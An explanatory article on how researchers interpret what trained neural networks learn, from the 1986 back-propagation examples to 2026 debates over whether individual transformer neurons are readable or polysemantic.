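# How researchers explain what a trained neural network has learned, and judge how well it learned it

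## What a trained network contains and what there is to explain

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple elements, called units or neurons. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are all neural networks. People write the code that runs and trains a network, but its behaviour also depends on numbers inside it, sometimes billions of them, which training sets automatically. Interpretability is the work of finding out what a network has learned and how it gets from an input to an output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite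 what is going on inside" (quoted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

### Units, weights and one forward pass

A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and adds its own bias, a constant. The total is the unit's net input. A fixed function turns the net input into the unit's activation, the single number it passes on. A common choice in the 1980s was the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives 0.5 for a net input of zero, nearly 1 for a large positive one (the unit is "on") and nearly 0 for a large negative one (the unit is "off"). Input units hold the data, output units hold the answer, and any units in between are hidden units. A forward pass computes the layers in order, from input to output.

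Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, give an example small enough to run by hand. The task is exclusive-or, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input connects to a single hidden unit and to the output unit, with a weight of 1 in both cases. The hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The hidden unit comes on only if its total input exceeds 1.5 (a threshold of 1.5 is equivalent to a bias of −1.5), and the output unit only if its total input exceeds 0.5. When the inputs are 1 and 0, the hidden unit receives 1 and stays off, so the output unit receives 1 and correctly comes on. When both inputs are 1, the hidden unit receives 2 and comes on, so the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and correctly stays off.

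Without the hidden unit, no choice of weights would work, because if either input alone is enough to push the total over the threshold, both together push it further over. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) had worked out many such limits for devices that decide by adding up weighted evidence. These devices had detectors between input and output, but the designer fixed them in advance, so nobody had to ask what they detected.

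### Training, and why hidden units raise a question

Training replaces the designer. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, start from small random weights and measure the error on a set of examples:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is an output unit's actual activation, d is the activation the trainer wanted, and the sum runs over all output units and all examples. For every weight w, the procedure computes the slope ∂E/∂w, which is how fast the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small step the other way, Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε sets the size of the step. A backward pass computes the slopes, starting with each output unit's share of the error, which follows directly from y − d. To find a hidden unit's share, the pass multiplies the share of each unit it feeds by the weight of the connection between them,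 adds the results, and scales the total by how sensitive the hidden unit is to its own input. One pass through all the examples is called a sweep, and training repeats the sweeps until the error is small. The weights start at random values because hidden units that began with equal weights would receive equal corrections and never come to differ.

The trainer supplies only inputs and desired outputs. As Marcus (2003) notes, an external programmer assigns meanings to the input and output units. The hidden units have no such labels. Their states, in the words of Rumelhart and colleagues, "are not specified by the task", so the learning procedure in effect determines what they represent. The exclusive-or problem shows that the result can differ from what a person would have chosen. In one network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained for 558 sweeps, the hidden unit came on when neither input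 was on, whereas in the hand-built version it comes on when both are. The two networks give the same four answers, so someone who knew the task and had checked every output would still not know what the hidden unit responded to.

### A network that can be explained completely

The best-known early case of someone looking inside is a network that detects mirror symmetry. It has six input units, each 0 or 1, two hidden units and one output unit, which should be on when the second half of the input mirrors the first. Of the 64 possible inputs, eight are symmetric. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it for 1,425 sweeps through all 64 and then printed the weights. One hidden unit had these, from the first input to the last:

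14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

The input 1 0 1 1 0 1 is symmetric, and its net input, excluding the bias, is 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0. Changing the third digit gives 1 0 0 1 0 1, which is not symmetric and has a net input of 14.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = −7.2, again excluding the bias.

Mirror-image positions carry weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the whole sum comes down to three differences:

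net input = 14.2 (x₁ − x₆) − 3.6 (x₂ − x₅) + 7.2 (x₃ − x₄)

A symmetric input makes all three differences zero, so the sum is zero. No other input does this, because the sizes of the weights are very nearly in the ratio 1:2:4 and each difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. If the outer pair differs, it contributes 4 (in units of about 3.6), and the other two pairs can offset at most 2 + 1 = 3 of that. If the outer pair matches and the inner pair differs, the inner pair contributes 2 and the middle pair can offset at most 1. If only the middle pair differs, there is nothing to offset its contribution. With the actual weights, every asymmetric input produces a sum at least 3.4 in size.

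Evenly spaced weights would fail because asymmetric arrangements can also balance. Minsky and Papert illustrate weighted sums with a seesaw that has pebbles at equal intervals. A pebble three steps to the left of the pivot balances two pebbles one and two steps to the right, so the board is level although the arrangement is not symmetric. With weights of sizes 1, 2 and 4, only symmetric arrangements balance.

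Both hidden units have negative biases, so a net input of zero leaves them off, and the output unit, with a bias of 6.4, comes on. The second hidden unit has almost exactly the first one's weights with the signs reversed, so an asymmetric input that pushes one of them down pushes the other up. For example, 1 0 0 1 0 1 gives the second unit +7.1. Each hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of −8.8, so one active hidden unit brings the output's net input to about 6.4 − 8.8 = −2.4, which turns the output unit off. This explanation accounts for all 64 inputs and also predicts the effect of changing a weight. In their longer account, Rumelhart and colleagues admit that the solution was more elegant than any they had thought of. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, consider the 1986 paper arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability,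 the branch of the field that tries to recover a network's internal workings.

### Three different things to ask

Several questions can be answered at once for this small network, and they are easy to confuse. Much of the later disagreement in the field comes from confusing them.

Researchers can ask what a network represents or what steps it computes. Here the hidden activations represent a mismatch between the two halves of the input, and the direction of the mismatch determines which hidden unit is on. The network subtracts mirrored inputs, weights the differences by powers of two, and suppresses the output if anything is left over. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability to 2021, when its proponents compared working out a network's steps to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. *Open Problems in Mechanistic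 Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two starting points for such research. One approach takes a network apart and looks for the role of each component, while the other starts with a concept and looks for components that correspond to it.

Accuracy alone does not show how good the learned solution is. The symmetry network saw all 64 inputs in training, so it could have scored perfectly by memorising the eight symmetric ones. Its weights show that it did not. In the same paper, Rumelhart and colleagues did hold back four facts from a second network, which learned two family trees, and it got them right. *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, a modern rerun of the symmetry experiment with slightly different settings, shows how misleading a score can be. Of 30 random starts, 20 reached a perfect score, and 17 of those had the 1:2:4 pattern, though not always with the largest weights on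 the same pair. Four others stuck at 87.5%, which is the score a network would get by always answering "not symmetric", since 56 of the 64 inputs are asymmetric.

The symmetry network's largest weight doubles with each extra pair of inputs, so with 20 inputs it would be 512 times the smallest. Minsky and Papert objected to perceptrons with fast-growing weights. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) quotes their argument that if storing the weights takes more memory than listing all the figures, that "strains the idea that the machine is making some kind of abstraction". The symmetry network does well by this test, since with 20 inputs it would need ten sizes of weight, while a list of symmetric patterns would have 1,024 entries.

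### Local and distributed codes

We can briefly describe what each hidden unit in the symmetry network does, but this is partly luck. A layer uses a local code if each thing it represents has its own unit, and a distributed code if each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network that uses both kinds of code. Eight input units, only one of which is on at a time, feed three hidden units, which feed eight output units. The output has to match the input. The input and output layers use a local code, but the hidden layer can't because it has only three units to distinguish eight inputs. After training, the hidden activations were as follows.

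| Active input | Hidden unit A | Hidden unit B | Hidden unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each row is different, so the output layer can recover which input was on. Only the whole row has a meaning. Hidden unit B, for example, is on for inputs 2 to 5, a group with no significance in the task. Half of the rows also use a unit that is half on, so the code is not the obvious one of numbering the inputs in binary, even though three on-off units have exactly the eight patterns needed. Someone who expected binary digits would have misread the rows.

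With n on-off units, a distributed code can distinguish up to 2ⁿ things, while a local code can distinguish only n. But distributed codes are harder to interpret, because there may be no sensible answer to what a given unit does. Researchers now call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, and Barez and colleagues report that neurons in modern networks often are. Many researchers therefore prefer to speak of features, which are properties of the input that a network may represent in a single neuron or in a direction across many neurons.

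### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models are nearly all transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it on. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. Writing h for the residual stream at all positions, Barez and colleagues give the step from layer ℓ − 1 to layer ℓ as

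h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

leaving out some rescaling for simplicity. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

The attention part moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. At each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions it may look at, converts the matches into proportions that add up to one, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Its neurons work the same way as the 1986 hidden units. Each one takes a weighted sum of the stream, adds a bias, and applies a non-linear function. The neuron's outgoing weights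 form a direction, and its activation determines how much of that direction the MLP adds to the stream.

Because heads and MLPs update the stream only by adding to it, the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus all the updates so far. This makes it much easier to study what a particular head or neuron contributed. The contributions are not independent, though, since each head and MLP works from what earlier ones have added.

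### Why reading every weight stops working

The symmetry network has 17 weights and biases. Mueller and colleagues describe how analysis changed as networks grew. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, researchers could read small networks by hand or prune larger ones until they were small enough to read. Later they used programs to extract rules from networks, but once networks passed a certain size, there were too many rules to understand. By the time the first large transformers arrived at the end of the 2010s, it had long been impractical to analyze networks neuron by neuron with the old techniques.

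A language model is hard to explain for reasons besides its size. The 1986 analysis relied on inputs with known meanings and a list of all 64 cases, and neither is available deep inside a language model. An attention head computes the proportions in which information flows anew for each text, rather than storing them as weights. Networks with different weights can also perform the same computation. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) reordered the hidden units of two small networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which altered every weight without changing the function. Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and layout together determine its behaviour on every possible input. In a sense they already contain the full answer, but not in a form anybody can use.

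If people fail to understand a network's weights only because they lack the patience to read them, a machine should succeed, and several groups tested this in November 2026. Takehi and colleagues at MIT had given the language model GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of four small game-playing networks, and it named all four games. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra failed all four times when it tried to pick out a flattering 270-million-parameter language model from weights alone. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, by Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), confirmed the success with the games and attributed it to the input layer, which records where objects sit on the board. A person can see much the same in a simple heatmap. On three new games, Astra could tell where things were on the board, but it usually failed to work out how the game was played, for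 example what each action did.

By contrast, two language models independently translated a network that Astra had written itself, without training, into ordinary code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. That network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. A trained network of the same kind uses nearly all of its weights and has no underlying design to recover.

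Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave image classifiers with about 125,000 weights to Claude Opus 5.5. In one trained to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle, Claude correctly found that the output weights fell into two groups. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found the groups, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it had named the classes using the dataset's usual order.

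Liu and Yang show most clearly when reading a network's weights fails. They planted known relationships in simulated patient data, trained networks on them, and asked Astra to recover the relationships. With 353 weights and no tools, it succeeded in all 12 runs. With 3,457 weights, it recovered an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. Astra wrote in its replies that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned and had instead approximated the network around a single typical patient. Once it had a tool for running the network on inputs of its choice, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the tool hid the weights and returned only predictions. This is good evidence for running networks rather than only reading their weights. But a description based on predictions alone covers only the relation between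 input and output, and explaining what the hidden units do requires a record of their activations.

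## Reading single neurons

Recording a hidden neuron's activation over many inputs shows when it fires (produces a large activation), but not how its firing affects later neurons. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe neurons as possible input variables for the layers after them, so a full reading of a neuron must cover both its causes and its effects. Most methods study what makes a neuron fire, which is easier. Much of a dispute that began in 2026 over whether neurons are readable at all concerns their effects on later neurons.

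### The family-tree network

Rumelhart and colleagues built their family-tree network to store facts about 24 people, 12 English and 12 Italian. The two trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Each fact consists of a person, a relationship and a second person. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", for instance, the network should turn on the output units for Colin's two aunts. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the trees' 104 facts for 1,500 sweeps.

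Each person has their own input unit, and these 24 units feed six hidden units. Because only one person unit is on at a time, a hidden unit's net input for Colin is the weight from Colin's unit plus the hidden unit's bias. Its 24 incoming weights therefore show how each person affects it. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians, unit 2 encoded a person's generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. None of these features is explicit in the input, where each person is one unit out of 24. Most of the other units ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart produced similar activations. What the network learned from one tree therefore carried over to the other, which allowed it to complete the four facts left out of training.

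Rumelhart and colleagues had taken a step to make the weights easier to read. After every update they shrank each weight by 0.2%, a procedure with the name weight decay. A weight that does nothing to reduce the error fades towards zero. A useful one settles where the shrinkage cancels the push from training, which happens when

w ∝ −∂E/∂w

so the final size of a weight indicates how much it helps to reduce the error. Some of the network's clarity therefore came from the way they trained it.

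These labels cover only the six units, which feed 12 more hidden units that have no labels. Knowing that unit 2 encodes generation does not explain how the network combines generation with "has-aunt" to arrive at an aunt.

### Receptive and projective fields

Neuroscientists call the pattern of input that drives a cell its receptive field. In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) argued that researchers also need to know a cell's projective field, the pattern of its outgoing connections. They trained a network to compute the curvature of a surface from its shading. The input units imitated cells in the retina, and 27 hidden units connected them to output units that represented how strongly the surface curved and in which direction.

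After training, many hidden units had receptive fields like those of cells in the visual cortex, with long excitatory strips beside inhibitory ones. Physiologists usually described such cells as detectors of edges or bars, but Lehky and Sejnowski had trained the network only on smoothly shaded surfaces, and its task did not involve finding edges. A physiologist who recorded only what made these units fire would therefore have misidentified their function. The units' outgoing connections were a better guide. Some units supplied the output layer with evidence about the orientation of the curvature, and others about whether the surface was convex or concave.

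### Finding the inputs that drive a neuron

Deep inside a network, a neuron's inputs come from other hidden units, so its incoming weights no longer correspond to familiar things, but researchers can sometimes still work from weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) treats certain attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, as producing a simple weighted summary of the surrounding text. After calibrating with one sample text, researchers can use the weights to find first-layer neurons that respond to the kind of text a word appears in, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method can find such neurons even if they never fire on the sample.

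More often, researchers run the network on a large collection of inputs, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the neuron, and look for what the top few have in common. The symmetry network shows how this can mislead. Its first hidden unit comes on for 28 of the 64 inputs, all those with a mismatch in one particular direction, including 1 0 0 0 0 0. The unit has positive weights from the first, third and fifth inputs and negative weights from the others, so the input that activates it most is 1 0 1 0 1 0, with a net input of 25, excluding the bias. Anyone who saw only that example would call the unit a detector of alternating digits.

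A collection of examples can also leave two explanations tied. If the top photographs all show dogs on grass, the neuron may respond to either. Activation maximisation avoids the collection by constructing an input from scratch. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wrote the problem as

x* = argmax a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on input x, and ρ fixes the input's overall size, since otherwise the activation could grow just because the numbers did. The procedure resembles training with the roles reversed. It holds the weights still, starts from a random image, computes how the activation would change with each pixel, and moves the pixels a small step uphill:

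x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

It then rescales the image and repeats the process. For a unit connected directly to the input, the result is a scaled copy of the unit's weights. In the symmetry network, that copy would include negative numbers and fractions, although real inputs contain only zeros and ones.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in image classifiers, where an unrestricted search often produces patterns that would never appear in a photograph. Later versions therefore maximise a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its weight, or shift and rotate the image between steps so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. The resulting image looks more natural, but this is partly due to the researcher's choice of penalty.

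### Network Dissection

A person has to name what the top images have in common, and two people may disagree. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced this judgment with a score. The method needs images in which people have already marked the pixels belonging to each of many concepts, such as "dog", "sky" or "striped". It works on convolutional networks, which apply the same unit at every position in an image, so each unit produces a map of activations.

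For each unit, the method sets a threshold that the activations exceed only 0.5% of the time. It enlarges the unit's map to the size of the image and marks the region above the threshold, M(x). It then compares this region with the region that people labelled with concept c, L_c(x):

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The score, called intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with each count summed over the images. The unit gets the name of its highest-scoring concept, and counts as a detector of that concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

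That threshold is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels in total and people labelled 3,000 as dog. An overlap of 600 pixels gives 600/3,400, or about 0.18. But an overlap of 154 pixels also passes, at 154/3,846, or about 0.04, even though about 85% of what the unit marks is not dog. The name "dog detector" means only that no other concept on the list fitted better. If the right concept is missing from the list, the method can't find it.

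The study's most informative test compared neurons with other directions in a layer's activation space. A layer's activations form a vector with one axis per neuron. Multiplying this vector by a random rotation matrix gives a new vector whose axes are mixtures of neurons. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer could undo it, and classifiers using the rotated layer do as well as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching axis fell steeply as the rotation increased. If concepts lay in arbitrary directions, the new axes should have matched about as many concepts as the neurons did.

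So training tends to line concepts up with individual neurons, which makes sense because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. But the test compares neurons only with random directions, so some other set of directions might match concepts better.

Overlap scores measure only what makes a unit fire. Deleting units gives some evidence of how they affect the network's output. *What One Neuron Knows* reports that removing a single unit associated with trees from an image-generating network reduced the number of trees by 53.3%. Google DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from trained networks, singly and in groups, and found that easily interpretable ones, such as "cat neurons", were no more important than neurons whose activity looked confusing. Meta AI (2020) trained image classifiers to have less class selectivity, which is a neuron's preference for one type of image, and found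 that this did little harm to their accuracy and sometimes improved it. Researchers who study only the neurons that are easy to interpret may therefore miss much of what a network relies on.

### Descriptions written by a language model

Language models have far too many neurons for people to inspect, and nobody has a list of labels covering everything in text. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated both describing neurons and scoring the descriptions. GPT-4 first read passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, with the activation shown for each token, and wrote a short description of the neuron. In a separate step, GPT-4 received only the description and new passages, and guessed the neuron's activation on each token. The description's score was the correlation between the guesses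 and the real activations.

The second step makes the description testable. A vague description such as "words in sentences" fits any text, so it doesn't help predict when the neuron activates and scores close to zero. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. When a score is low, the neuron may have no short description, GPT-4 may have missed it, or GPT-4 may have found the right description but simulated the neuron badly. A high score doesn't show what the neuron contributes to the output.

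A description of a neuron that fits one kind of text also may not fit another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which examined a language model that Google released in 2018. They collected the sentences that most activated a given neuron from several bodies of text. The top sentences from one body of text often had an obvious common theme, but the same neuron's top sentences from another had a different, also obvious, theme. A researcher who used only one set would have felt sure that its theme described the neuron. The illusion also appeared for directions made up of many neurons, so studying those instead of single neurons would not have avoided it. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the texts, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

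### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

Some neurons seem to respond to several themes, even within one set of inputs. The standard examples come from *Zoom In*, a study of the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1 by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They argued that most of its neurons were understandable and that the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits. They also described an awkward exception, polysemantic neurons such as 4e:55, which responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs.

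A second example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that detected cars. A window detector excited it when the windows were at the top of its receptive field, and a wheel detector excited it when the wheels were at the bottom. But in the next layer, the car detector's strongest connections went to several neurons that seemed to detect mainly dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that the network mixed cars in with dogs to save neurons, since a photograph rarely shows both in the same place. They called this superposition, which would let a network store more features than it has neurons.

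If neurons are arbitrary mixtures, reading them one at a time is a waste of effort. *Curve Detectors*, from the same research programme, says that if every neuron and its connections were meaningful, researchers would have a path to explaining entire networks. Researchers largely came to accept the more pessimistic view. In 2023, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0. Many groups turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of learned directions.

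In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew both of the examples he had helped make famous. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had mistaken the limits of their tools for disorder in the network. Leiphone's *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!"), a detailed account of the essay in the Chinese technology press, explains the new reading of neuron 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. The pointed face of a fox, a burst of flame, the V-shaped spray from a fireboat and the fronts of cars all excite it. Round shapes inhibit it most. Cammarata's team found this by looking at both extremes of the neuron's activation and by forcing the synthesised images to follow patterns of activation that real photographs produce. The older procedure tended to add whiskers and fur because the training photographs included so many cats and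 dogs.

According to Cammarata, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, and their output goes to circuits for both cars and dogs. He says the synthesised images showed dogs because the training set had more dogs than cars. He adds that no later neuron recovers the car from the combination, whereas one would expect some neuron to do so if the network had stored the car there. He and Olah never found another example of this kind, and he knows of no published one.

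The argument about the car circuit is the better of the two because anyone with the network can check its claim about connections. The V shape is easier to doubt because Cammarata arrived at it after seeing what the neuron responded to, and almost any handful of pictures has some outline in common. To settle the matter, someone would have to use the description to predict the neuron's response to new images, including V shapes unlike any in the original set and cat faces without a V. Even if both readings are right, ruling out superposition in two cases does not show that it is absent elsewhere.

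Cammarata offers an alternative explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. He proposes that neurons grow like branches, extending from one thing to a related one. A neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron looks arbitrary to anyone who did not follow it through training. Cammarata also squeezed a layer of 480 neurons in InceptionV1 into 10 and retrained the network. Superposition predicts that unrelated features should crowd together in the remaining neurons. Leiphone reports that each neuron stayed readable but covered more. One, for example, responded to curves at many angles. When Cammarata gave InceptionV1 modern architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

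The squeezing experiment is evidence against a general rule that networks combine unrelated things in the same neuron whenever space runs short. But it covers only one layer of an image classifier, and the people who judge whether a neuron is readable expect it to be.

### Goodfire's measurements in a language model

In the same essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. OpenAI's automated project, which he started, had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

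The word "pole" reflects how neurons in these models work. In a current transformer, a typical MLP neuron computes its activation from two weighted sums of the residual stream x:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z)

The first sum, g·x, acts as a gate. When it is strongly negative, SiLU is close to zero, so the activation, a, is small whatever the value of u·x. When it is large and positive, the gate is open and a has the same sign as u·x. A positive activation adds a multiple of the neuron's output direction, w, to the stream, and a negative one subtracts it. A neuron can therefore have two separate roles, one for each sign, or pole, of its activation. It is easier to find a single role for each pole than for each neuron.

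Cammarata warns that the percentages also depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be counted as one subject or several depending on how strict one is.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, replaced some of these judgements with measurements. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. To test whether weak activations matter, they first set 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons to zero on each token, which left only the 320 most strongly activated out of 4,096. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts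 text, rose by 2.9%. It should have risen far more if most of the important information lay in weak activations across thousands of neurons.

They then grouped each neuron's strong firings into modes, according to which earlier neurons had driven the firing and which later neurons had used it. Two firings on texts that look unrelated belong to the same mode if they run through the same connections. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) had used a related idea to split polysemantic neurons in image networks into several "virtual" neurons, one for each circuit. In the Qwen model, most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

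AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used the descriptions to simulate neurons' strong activations token by token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and substituting the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that this procedure could repair. Agents also used the descriptions to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text.

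The simulation test clearly improves on the 2023 correlation score, because it measures whether the description captures the part of the neuron's behaviour that the model uses. The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron responds to Colorado, almost any passage about something else is easy to tell apart from the ones that activate it. Passages about Utah would be a harder comparison. All these results concern strong activations, above roughly the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so the descriptions are largely untested on everything in between.

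In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits made only of neurons.

### What a neuron writes

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied neurons through their outputs, as Lehky and Sejnowski had done with their 27 hidden units. Because a transformer neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, its projective field begins with one fixed direction. A tool called the J-lens translates such a direction into words. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, neuron 2760 of layer 28 fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the apostle John as author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", although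 the neuron would look polysemantic from its inputs alone. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This answers another objection to studying neurons, that each layer might use its own code. A third objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that they are, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

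The John neuron makes the disagreement about polysemanticity more precise, because it responds to two unrelated topics, passwords and the Gospels, but has one effect on the model's output. Researchers who want to know which neurons helped to produce an answer can work from outputs. But they can't rely on this neuron to detect when a model is processing something about passwords, because it also activates for the Gospels. The 1% figure doesn't refute superposition in general, either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is much greater, but not in the neurons, partly because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference.

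### Does the sparsity hold across models?

Goodfire's 2.9% comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold (36 × 21.5/37.9 ≈ 20). The same pattern held in all four families of dense models (models without experts).

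| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes the shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If its neurons count too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% under a more efficient rule that ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router. An expert receives only the tokens that the router sends to it, and these may already resemble each other. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective.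 Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

These results are strong evidence that a large model's processing of a word is too complex to read off. With 286,000 neurons involved in processing a single token, even a perfect label for each would give a person too long a list to work through. The results don't show whether the labels are correct, because a model could use a great many neurons that each have one clear function. The same group has not yet published a study that tests Cammarata's 90% figure directly.

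The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that much of the original case for interpretability was that it would help explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. An average rise in loss of 2.9% could mean almost no change on ordinary prose and a large rise on the rare texts that matter most for safety. The BERT illusion raises the same worry about descriptions of neurons, which may fit only the texts used to produce them.

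Several well-known researchers doubted that the essay changed much. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic impression.

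Potts's remark came before the companion paper, which replaced at least part of the hunch with measurements. Hilton's figure seems to conflict with Cammarata's 90%, possibly because the two measure different things. A person can label a neuron without understanding the calculation it takes part in, as with the generation unit in the family-tree network. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

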